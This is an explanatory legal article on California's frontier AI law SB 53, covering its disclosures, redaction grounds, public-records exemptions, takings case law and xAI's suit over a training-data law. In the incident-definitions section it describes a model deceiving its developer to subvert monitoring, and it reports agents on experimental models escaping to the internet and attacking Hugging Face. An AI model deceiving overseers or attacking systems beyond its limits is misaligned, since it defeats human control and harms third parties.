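# Redaction, trade secrets and public-records exemptions under California's frontier AI law (SB 53)

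## What the law publishes, what it sends to the state and what it leaves private

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, is a California statute covering the most powerful AI models and the companies that build them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Its first obligations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *National Law Review* article *California's SB 53* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to disclose some information to the public and some to a state office in confidence, but it does not require a licence to train or release a model.

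The information SB 53 requires companies to disclose can be sensitive. Details of how a company protects its model from theft are useful to thieves, and details of how it tests the model may be useful to rivals. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact parts of the documents they publish, and it exempts other documents from the state's public-records law.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), traces the law to SB 1047, a much broader bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed that bill, then convened a working group of experts on how to regulate frontier AI models. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025. The next month, Wiener expanded SB 53 to draw on the report's recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

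The working group called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the statute, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the power to check. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "very light-touch" because the bill requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk but sets no particular standard for the explanation. The law therefore relies mainly on what developers disclose.

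### Which companies the law covers

The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained or begun training such a model. A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

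Frontier developers with revenue above the law's threshold must disclose much more than smaller ones. When a smaller frontier developer releases a model, its transparency report needs only seven things: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These items are unlikely to include trade secrets. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps it took under its frontier AI framework.

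The framework is a separate document that only large frontier developers have to publish, describing how the company approaches ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of third-party assessors, and the security around unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). So nearly all the material a company might want to redact comes from the large developers.

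### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

The disclosures do not concern AI harms in general. **Catastrophic risk** means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

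- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Bias, defamation and ordinary fraud against individual customers will nearly always fall below the threshold, even if many people complain.

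A **critical safety incident**, the event that a frontier developer must report to the state, is any of these four:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

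Only the deception category can apply before any harm occurs. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, later filed against OpenAI, describes the attack as lasting about two and a half days and involving hundreds of agents. Yet the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions help explain that position. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts as a materialised catastrophic risk only at the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Deception is reportable only if it targets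 the developer and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes instead of SB 53.

The whistleblower protections for employees that SB 53 added to the Labor Code use a slightly wider definition. Its four categories cover any foundation model, not only those above the computing threshold, and they include theft of weights that causes property damage, even if nobody is injured.

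### Where each document goes

The public can read two kinds of document on the developer's website, the framework and the transparency report. The developer may include the transparency report in a longer document such as a system card, the technical description that developers commonly release with a model.

Three kinds of report go to government in confidence. Frontier developers send critical safety incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, and members of the public may send them too. Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a single secure portal for both the incident reports and the summaries. The third kind comes from covered employees, whose jobs include assessing,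 managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to act.

The internal-use summary fills a gap in the published documents. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the summaries on the grounds that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

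The company keeps everything else private. SB 53 requires only summaries of its risk assessments, both in the transparency report and in the submission to Cal OES, so the full assessments stay in-house. The original wording of any passage the company redacts also stays private, but the company must retain it for five years. SB 53 sets no retention period for the full assessments. Accounts of events that fall short of a critical safety incident also stay private unless the company chooses to release them or another law requires it.

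| Item | Who produces it | When | Who may read it | Provision that protects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developer | Reviewed at least yearly; a materially changed version, with reasons, within 30 days | Anyone | Redaction clause, section 22757.12(f) |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone | Redaction clause, section 22757.12(f) |
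| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer (mandatory) or member of the public (voluntary) | Within 15 days of discovery, for developers | Cal OES, and others in government to whom the state passes it | Records exemption, section 22757.13(f) |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing | Personnel with a specific need to know | Records exemption, section 22757.13(f); access limits, section 22757.13(b)(2) |
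| Covered employee report | Covered employee | No deadline | The recipient the employee chose, and others in government to whom the state passes it | Records exemption, section 22757.13(f), for copies in state hands |
| Full risk assessments | Developer | As its own framework provides | The company and anyone it chooses to show | None needed while no agency holds a copy |
| Unredacted text of published documents | Developer that redacts | Kept for five years | The company and anyone it chooses to show | Redaction clause, section 22757.12(f), which also imposes the duty to keep it |

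Cal OES or the Attorney General may share confidential incident reports and reports from covered employees with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Internal-use summaries have the smallest readership of any document sent to the state, because this sharing power does not extend to them and SB 53 does not require the anonymised annual reports, which begin in 2027, to cover them. In those reports, Cal OES must describe critical safety incidents and the Attorney General must describe reports from covered employees.

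### Two protections with different reach

Under section 22757.12(f) of the Business and Professions Code, a developer that "publishes documents to comply with this section" may redact them where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits.

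The exemption in section 22757.13(f) is from the California Public Records Act (CPRA), which dates from 1968. The CPRA lets members of the public request copies of documents that a government agency holds, and the agency must provide them unless an exemption applies. The right covers only existing documents, so officials do not have to answer questions or create records for a requester, as San Diego County explains in *The California Public Records Act*. *Government Code section 7920.530*, in Public.Law's edition, defines public records broadly, to include "any writing containing information relating to the conduct of the public's business" that a state or local agency has prepared, owned, used or retained.

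A private company is not an agency, so nobody can use the CPRA to demand a memo from its files. But the CPRA covers writings about public business that an agency has "retained", including a copy the company sends to Cal OES. Without an exemption, anyone could request that copy. Section 22757.13(f) exempts critical safety incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employee reports. Exemptions in statutes outside the CPRA are common, and the First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act Primer* counts several hundred of them.

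The exemption covers the whole of any document that is one of the three kinds of report, including harmless passages, and neither the company nor Cal OES has to find a trade secret in it first. The stated reason for the exemption also differs from the grounds for redaction. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify a limit on public access with findings, and the Legislature found that releasing the contents of these reports could endanger the public or hamper the handling of an incident. The finding does not mention trade secrets, which are the first ground listed for redaction.

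A developer cannot rely on the redaction clause to black out lines in what it sends to Cal OES. This holds even for the internal-use summary. The duty to send that summary is in the same section as the clause, but sending a document in confidence is not publishing it. The developer writes the summary, however, so it has a good deal of control over how much detail goes in. The records exemption does not apply to a company's published framework. It also does not bar anyone at the company from speaking, so the company may still publish its own account of an incident it has reported. That account needs no redaction marks, but the developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in it.

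If a critical safety incident puts anyone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force or a local public safety agency, within 24 hours of discovering this. The public-records exemption covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". Read literally, it does not cover a notice sent to a county sheriff, even though that notice may describe the same event as the confidential report that reaches Cal OES two weeks later. Because the sheriff's office is an agency under the CPRA, it would need some other exemption to withhold the notice.

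## Deciding whether a passage is a trade secret

A developer that wants to redact part of a framework or transparency report will usually first consider whether the passage is a trade secret. The term appears in four provisions of SB 53, none of which defines it. About six weeks after Newsom signed the bill, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were still working out how to protect their trade secrets under the law.

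### The definition

A California court would most likely turn to the state's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the statute under which companies sue over stolen secrets. Section 3426.1(d) of the Civil Code defines a trade secret as information, such as a formula, method, technique or process, that meets two conditions:

1. it derives independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known to the public or to other people who could profit from disclosing or using it;
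2. its owner makes efforts to keep it secret that are reasonable under the circumstances.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has nearly the same test, so the choice between the two will rarely matter.

For the first condition, courts consider whether the information would be valuable to a competitor. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, cites several of these decisions in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which it filed in a lawsuit over a different California disclosure law. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court found independent economic value in information that a competitor would find valuable. In *O2 Micro v. Monolithic Power Systems* (2006), a federal court accepted that a novel combination of facts can be a trade secret even if each fact is public.

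*Whyte* also gives examples of reasonable efforts, such as telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it, and controlling entry to the plant. xAI lists comparable modern measures: its employees sign confidentiality provisions, their access to datasets depends on their role and expires when a project ends, and the company runs simulated security breaches. Most large AI companies could probably show similar efforts for their training code. They would find it harder to do so for a slide deck sent to the whole company, or to contractors who had not signed a confidentiality agreement.

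Much of what an AI company knows can meet these two conditions. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model architecture, system prompts, computing resources, research ideas and business strategies as possible trade secrets. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could qualify.

The more general a passage is, the harder it is to claim as a trade secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, contrasts "nuts and bolts" information, such as the exact recipe for a food, with general descriptions that reveal little about how a company works. A rival can copy a recipe, but it gains much less from learning that a company filters its training data, since every serious developer does. SB 53 mostly requires descriptions of a company's approach and summaries of its results, so a developer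 can often comply without disclosing the kind of detail that would support a strong trade secret claim.

### "Necessary", and the developer's own

A passage can contain a real trade secret and still not qualify for redaction. SB 53 permits only redactions that are "necessary to protect" the secret, but it does not define "necessary". The California Legislature directed courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, and it stated its intent "to create more transparency". Both favour reading "necessary" strictly, so that the developer removes only as much as it must. For example, the developer should replace an exact figure with a range if that would protect the secret, and should remove only three words from a paragraph if only those words reveal it.

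"Necessary" can also be read more loosely, since lawyers often use it to mean "reasonably needed". A company could argue that nobody can predict exactly which details a rival would find useful. That argument has some force where a few details together reveal a method, but much less where the company has redacted a whole page to hide one number.

On either reading, the word limits how much a company may remove but does not require it to weigh the secret against the public's need for the information. Hattingh, writing two weeks before Newsom signed the bill, gave the example of a company that invents a cheap new way to test a model for danger, which any rival could reproduce after learning its basic premise. The company could redact the entire testing procedure and still comply, although outside researchers would most want to examine that procedure. The enacted text has no exception for cases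 like this.

The other limit is that SB 53 protects only "the frontier developer's trade secrets", and a safety document may contain secrets that belong to someone else. For example, an outside evaluator may have spent years writing its test questions, or a cloud supplier may treat the design of its data centres as confidential. Read literally, the phrase does not even cover a secret belonging to the developer's parent company, though SB 53 defines the term "affiliate" and uses it when counting revenue.

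Martinez (2025) suggests a way for a developer to redact a supplier's trade secret. The developer may also redact where necessary to comply with federal or state law, so it could argue that trade-secret law forbids it to publish the secret. A confidentiality agreement is only a contract, but a company that breaches one by publishing a secret may be liable for misappropriation under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which gives the argument some support. A good reply is that if the duty to comply with other laws already protected everyone's trade secrets, the Legislature had no reason to specify the frontier developer's.

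According to Martinez, a developer may breach its agreement with the supplier if it redacts too little and face a penalty if it redacts too much. For a large frontier developer, that penalty can reach $1 million per violation. Confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures required by law, but the exception may not cover details that the developer chose to include. Martinez therefore advises companies to name SB 53 disclosures explicitly in their contracts, and perhaps to notify the other party before publishing. A developer can often avoid the conflict by describing the supplier's work in general terms, since the summaries that SB 53 requires seldom call for an evaluator's actual questions.

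### Applying the test to AI safety documents

**Training methods** are the strongest candidates for trade-secret protection. A technique that produces a more capable model from the same data is useful to a rival as soon as it leaks, and companies guard such techniques closely. Failed experiments can also qualify, because a rival that learns what doesn't work can avoid trying it.

The case for treating **computing power** as a trade secret is more mixed. Comparing the amount of computing used to train a model with the model's performance shows how efficient the company's methods are. xAI similarly argues that competitors could use the size of its datasets to find gaps in their own training. But a developer that publishes a report on a frontier model has already revealed that the model's training passed SB 53's computing threshold. The exact total could still be valuable, but SB 53 does not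 require it, so a company can leave it out.

**Evaluation scores** as a class are hard to defend as trade secrets, because companies advertise the good ones. In its motion, for example, xAI claims secrecy for the data that goes into its models, but points to the "model cards" it publishes on their performance and argues that such test reports help consumers far more than raw data does. Once a company releases a model, a rival with an account can also run many of the same tests. A score keeps more of its value as a secret if it comes from a version that outsiders cannot use, such as one without its safety training, or if it would reveal how a private test works.

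The design of a **safeguard** can also be a trade secret. A filter that catches dangerous requests cheaply and rarely blocks harmless ones has commercial value for any company that sells a model. The developer may worry more that attackers will study the design to defeat it. That concern is a reason to consider the cybersecurity and public-safety grounds, but it doesn't support a trade-secret claim, which depends on commercial value.

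**Findings of danger** are the most awkward case. Suppose a test shows that a model gives a beginner real help in growing a pathogen. The company could lose customers and face regulatory scrutiny if the result were published, but those losses alone do not make the result a trade secret. A trade secret must be valuable because other people don't know it, and a rival cannot build a better product from knowing that someone else's model did badly on a safety test. The company might argue that rivals could still profit by quoting the result to its customers. A court is unlikely to accept that argument, because it would make almost any damaging fact about a business a trade secret, including a product defect or a lawsuit.

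The company can argue more persuasively that a finding of danger also reveals what the model can do. If an unreleased model can design a working pathogen, it can probably do other advanced biology, and rivals would learn that this level of ability is achievable. Hattingh accepts that a company's achievement of a capability can be a trade secret if the company treats it as one and would lose its lead by revealing it. The argument is strongest while the model remains inside the company. It is weaker by the time a transparency report is due, because the company is then about to sell the same capability.

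The cause of a bad result may be a trade secret even if the result is not. A rival learns little from "the model failed our biology test" but learns something about training from "the model failed after we stopped filtering these three kinds of data." A careful redaction would remove the explanation and leave the failure. A developer that published its good results and redacted the bad ones could also breach SB 53's separate ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

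Companies nevertheless have a reason to claim more trade secrets than they could prove. Hattingh points out that whether information is a trade secret is often uncertain until someone contests it in court. Until then, a company can treat any arguable claim as valid.

### What earlier publication does to a claim

Information that is generally known cannot be a trade secret. If a developer has described a method in a research paper, an earlier framework or a system card, it cannot make the method secret again by redacting it from a later document. A public talk by one of its engineers may also end the secrecy. Before redacting a passage, a lawyer would search what the company has published and ask the technical staff what they have said in public.

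A developer can also lose its trade secret claim if a rival publishes the method, even if the developer worked it out for itself and told nobody. But two companies can each hold the same trade secret if both discovered it independently and kept it secret, because the information is still not generally known.

More often, a company has published only part of a technique. It may have said that it trains models on their own corrected mistakes, but not how it corrects them. The general idea is then public, but the details may still be secret. A known technique can also be part of a secret if nobody outside the company knows how well it works in a new setting. Hattingh's list of possible AI secrets includes such novel applications of known methods.

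Competitors' publications are useful evidence of whether a passage is a trade secret, even when they don't reveal the same facts. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks as an industry practice. If several of them routinely report a certain kind of test result without apparent harm, another company will struggle to explain why the same kind of result is valuable only if kept secret. Hattingh applies this reasoning to training data, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries and that it would be "highly unusual" for a description at that level of detail to contain a trade secret.

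### How courts treat compelled disclosure

The redaction clause also protects SB 53 against challenges under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property protected by the Takings Clause.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and Congress later allowed the agency to publish such data. Publishing the data that Monsanto submitted while federal law promised confidentiality would be a taking, because the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed, since it knew the terms when it applied to register its products.

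Under *Monsanto*, a law with a redaction clause takes nothing from developers as long as they can remove their trade secrets. But the clause may also create the expectation of confidentiality that *Monsanto* protects. Hattingh warned that an unqualified promise of trade-secret protection could make it harder for states to demand more disclosure later. By the reasoning in *Monsanto*, California would face less legal risk if it applied any new terms only to information that companies developed after the change.

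The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, went further in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report their ingredients and let the state publish them if doing so could reduce health risks. The court struck the law down even though Massachusetts had never promised secrecy. It was enough that American law had traditionally let the companies keep their recipes secret. The lead opinion held that a state must show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable trade secrets. An AI developer could cite *Reilly* if California tried to make it publish a genuine trade secret it had redacted. The state could answer that preventing mass casualties is more than a possible benefit, and that the First Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in California.

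Ninth Circuit decisions bind the federal courts in California. In one, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), drug companies challenged an Oregon law that requires them to report prices, costs and revenues to the state. Oregon publishes the information unless it is a trade secret, and it may publish even a trade secret if the public interest requires it. According to the legal blog Inverse Condemnation, the state had not published any trade secrets under this exception. A trial judge ruled that doing so would be a taking, but the Ninth Circuit reversed.

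The companies had challenged the law as a whole rather than any particular disclosure. The court applied the three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and found that none of them favoured the companies. These factors are a regulation's economic impact, its interference with investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on a separate free-speech claim, agreed that the takings claim failed. Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, he reasoned, so no company could reasonably expect absolute protection there. SB 53 has no such exception, so an AI developer has a better basis for expecting secrecy than the drug companies had, and *Stolfi* would help California less if the state tried to make a developer publish a real secret. The industry association has asked the Supreme Court to review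 the decision. One question in its petition, PhRMA (2026), is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack protected expectations in their trade secrets.

### xAI's suit over training data

The first major test involving AI concerns AB 2013, which has no redaction clause and makes no exception for trade secrets. The law took effect on the same day as SB 53's first obligations. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems available to Californians, and it covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources of the datasets, their size and any cleaning.

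xAI, now known as SpaceXAI, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025. Its complaint described the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company makes three constitutional claims: that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague to follow. The takings claim comes in two versions. One is that California appropriates the secrets outright, and the other is that the regulation does so much damage to their value that it amounts to a taking under *Penn Central*. Hattingh knew of no case in which anyone had won the first kind of claim over a trade secret.

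On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case proceeds. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had standing to sue, because it had published only a limited summary and the state had not ruled out enforcement. On the takings claim, he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too generally. xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data, and had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

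The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which a state can compel with a weaker justification than it needs for most speech. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. He found the vagueness claim premature, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

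xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Bernal has paused the case in his court during the appeal, and AB 2013 remains in force. The parties still disagree about how specific a secret must be. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company has yet to identify one specific trade secret that it would have to publish.

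xAI's takings claim against AB 2013 poses little threat to SB 53. xAI objects that AB 2013 gives it no way to designate information as confidential and does not require developers to warn the public of any danger. SB 53 has a redaction clause and deals with dangers to the public. Hattingh also expects SB 53 to withstand a takings challenge better than AB 2013, because it exempts trade secrets and serves a more urgent public interest.

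The March ruling also suggests how a court might examine a disputed redaction, although Bernal was deciding a different question, whether to suspend a law. A developer that defended a redaction by saying that training methods are valuable in general would be making much the same argument he rejected. It would have a stronger case if it identified what is unusual about its own method.

A redaction clause does less to protect a law against the First Amendment claim, because xAI objects to being made to speak at all. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI on this point could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in other states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief on the other side, which argues for a relaxed standard of review when a law requires disclosure of accurate information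 about a commercial product.

xAI has also created an overlap between the two California laws. For its AB 2013 summary, its motion cites a document called *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, a title that matches the document SB 53 requires. A company that combines the two disclosures cannot rely on SB 53's redaction clause to remove what AB 2013 requires, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact.

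### A worked example

Suppose that Tamarack, an invented large frontier developer, is preparing its framework for publication. Three passages in the draft worry its lawyer. Passage 1 describes a training method and its effect on a test score. Passage 2 names the places where Tamarack stores its model weights and the staff who can reach them, and passage 3 reproduces questions from a virology evaluation. Passages 2 and 3 mainly raise security and public-safety concerns, which have their own grounds in SB 53. Passage 1 reads:

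> We repeat our threshold tests whenever we change how we train a model. In March we began retraining models on their own failed answers, corrected by a second model, at a ratio of one corrected answer to every four new problems. This raised the score on our biological-weapons test from 48% to 67%. We apply stronger safeguards at 60%.

The lawyer finds that about forty employees know the recipe, all of them have signed confidentiality agreements, and none has discussed it in public. Two rivals have published papers on retraining models on corrected mistakes, but neither paper mentions a second model or gives a ratio. Tamarack included the earlier score of 48% in its last transparency report.

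The first and last sentences should stay unredacted. They explain when Tamarack tests its models and what it does about the results, which SB 53 requires the framework to describe, and a rival could not profit from either sentence.

The second sentence contains a trade secret. The ratio and the use of a second model are unknown outside the company, and a competitor could copy them within weeks. Removing only those details would not be enough. The general idea of retraining on mistakes is public, but rivals don't know that it can produce the 19-point gain reported in the next sentence, and they would learn exactly what to try from the two sentences together. Tamarack also has to remove either the rest of the description of the method or the scores.

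Tamarack should redact the method and leave the scores. A reader doesn't need the method to understand the risk, which is that one change in training took a model past the company's own danger threshold. Redacting the scores would hide that fact and protect very little, since the old score is already public and Tamarack will have to summarize the new result when it releases the model. Rivals could learn from the scores that a large gain is available somewhere, but this would help them little because every company in the industry is already looking for one.

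The published version reads:

> We repeat our threshold tests whenever we change how we train a model. In March we [redacted]. This raised the score on our biological-weapons test from 48% to 67%. We apply stronger safeguards at 60%.

Tamarack could instead have written "In March we changed our training method" and left no visible gap. SB 53 does not list training recipes among the subjects a framework must cover, so leaving out the details would probably count as an omission, which needs no legal justification. The lawyer prefers the redaction because someone could argue that the method is part of how Tamarack assesses its thresholds.

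If one of the forty employees had presented the recipe and its results at a conference, Tamarack would have to publish the sentence in full. If Tamarack had licensed the method from another company, the secret would not be Tamarack's, and the lawyer would need a different ground for removing the words, even though they would be just as useful to rivals.

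## Redacting for cybersecurity, public safety, national security or another law

SB 53 also lets developers redact information to protect their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It defines none of these terms. Like trade-secret redactions, these must be "necessary", but the developer has to point to a danger or a legal duty instead of commercial value. The bill's history offers little guidance. In a statement reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, Senator Wiener mentioned redaction only as a way "to protect intellectual property".

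Under SB 53, a developer "may" redact but never has to, so a company that publishes a dangerous detail does not breach the redaction clause. The rule for the state's own annual reports is stricter. Officials "shall not include" information that would compromise much the same interests that redaction protects.

### The developer's own cybersecurity

The cybersecurity ground fits details that would help someone break into the developer's systems, such as network layouts, alert settings and unpatched flaws. Disclosure must harm the developer's own security. If a company finds a flaw in a widely used program and patches its own copy, publishing the flaw would no longer endanger the company but would endanger everyone else who runs the program. The company would need to rely on the public safety ground instead.

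Developers can easily stretch this ground, because any description of a defence gives an attacker some information. The problem is greatest for unreleased model weights. The framework must describe the developer's approach to securing them against theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff, and that section would be especially useful to a thief. But if a developer could redact the whole section, the Legislature would have had no reason to require it. The Assembly committee expected "a summary of the cybersecurity safeguards", which is a reasonable guide to how much should remain public.

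*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists practices that such a summary could cover, and that leading developers might or might not be using. They include insider threat detection, access controls and confidential computing (which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it). A company can disclose that it uses all three without helping a thief much, since a competent thief would already plan for them. But disclosing the hardware model, the size of transfer that triggers an alarm, and the names of the people with access could save an attacker weeks of work.

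The working group also warned that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. This is an old idea in cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. Taken literally, it would leave almost nothing to redact on this ground. In practice, defenders keep many details private to slow attackers down and gain more time to notice them, which is a good reason to redact an alarm setting. But if publishing one sentence would let a thief take the weights, the company needs to fix its security as well as redact the sentence.

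Deciding whether to redact a missing safeguard is harder. A statement such as "We do not yet monitor the staff who can copy our weights" would be especially useful to a thief, but it may also be what the public most needs to know. A developer can often disclose the weakness in less detail. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A company could disclose that it has not reached its target level without saying which control is missing. Because the law bans misleading statements, the company could not redact the weakness and then describe its security as complete.

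### Public safety

Public safety covers information that would help someone hurt people, such as a model's correct answers to questions about growing a pathogen, or a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). The danger can come from any company's model, can fall on anyone, and can be much smaller than a catastrophic risk. But publication must make injury more likely, so bad press or general alarm would not be enough. A redaction also doesn't protect anyone if the same information is in a textbook.

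A developer could stretch this ground to cover its worst test results by arguing that a report showing a model is good at helping with biological weapons would help terrorists choose which model to use. The argument has some merit, but it would let developers redact the results of catastrophic-risk assessments whenever they were alarming, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarize those results. A developer would have a stronger case for redacting the prompts that produced the dangerous answers, because a reader could reuse them.

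### General risks and specific vulnerabilities

The working group made a similar distinction. In its view, developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. But they should disclose specific vulnerabilities to those who can fix them before telling everyone else.

In AI, the people who can fix a problem may work at many companies. The working group noted that a jailbreak written for one model often works on others, so a developer that finds one may need to warn its rivals as well as the businesses that build products on its model. It added that the infrastructure for passing on such warnings was "sorely needed".

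SB 53 adopts only part of this advice. Its redaction clause lets a developer withhold the details of a vulnerability but does not require the developer to warn anyone or set a date for publishing the details. A company could therefore redact a jailbreak that also works on rivals' models without telling those rivals about it.

Software security has more developed disclosure practices. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes the details later. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix the problem. If the maker meets that deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. The deadline matters because some makers would otherwise put off the fix indefinitely. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within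 about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the deadline expires, without revealing how to exploit it.

Biologists face a different problem, because nobody can patch the human body. In 2011 two research teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Nobody had a good system for giving those details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing them in full, one by a vote of 12 to 6. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department withheld the genetic sequence of what appeared to be a new botulinum toxin, because there was no known treatment. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public.

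Most cybersecurity redactions should follow the software model, because the reason for secrecy is mostly gone once the developer has fixed the flaw and other affected companies have had time to do the same. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen are closer to the biological cases, and a developer may have to withhold them for much longer. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to restore text when the danger passes. But its redaction clause applies "when a frontier developer publishes documents", so the developer should have to justify each redaction again whenever it publishes a revised version.

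### Who decides what affects national security

The national-security ground applies to material such as the results of tests run with an intelligence agency, a model's ability to defeat military systems, or evidence of how a foreign government tried to steal model weights. The harm must be to the security of the United States, so embarrassment to the government doesn't qualify, and a developer needs another ground to redact a passage that would endanger only an ally.

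The broadest version of the argument is that America's lead in AI is itself a matter of national security, so anything that helps a Chinese competitor harms the country. A developer could support it by quoting a joint statement of 2 December 2026, in which the NSA (the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government) and two other federal offices called American leadership "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure". If this argument were enough, a company could redact any useful technical detail without meeting the requirements for a trade secret. A court would probably want a more specific account of what an adversary could do with the passage.

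The developer initially decides what to redact. SB 53 does not require it to consult a federal agency or obtain a certificate, even though a private company may not know what foreign governments have already discovered. Courts often defer to the executive branch on national security, but that deference is owed to officials with access to intelligence, so a company's lawyers have a weaker claim to it. A written request from the NSA would therefore be useful, though not conclusive, evidence that a redaction was necessary.

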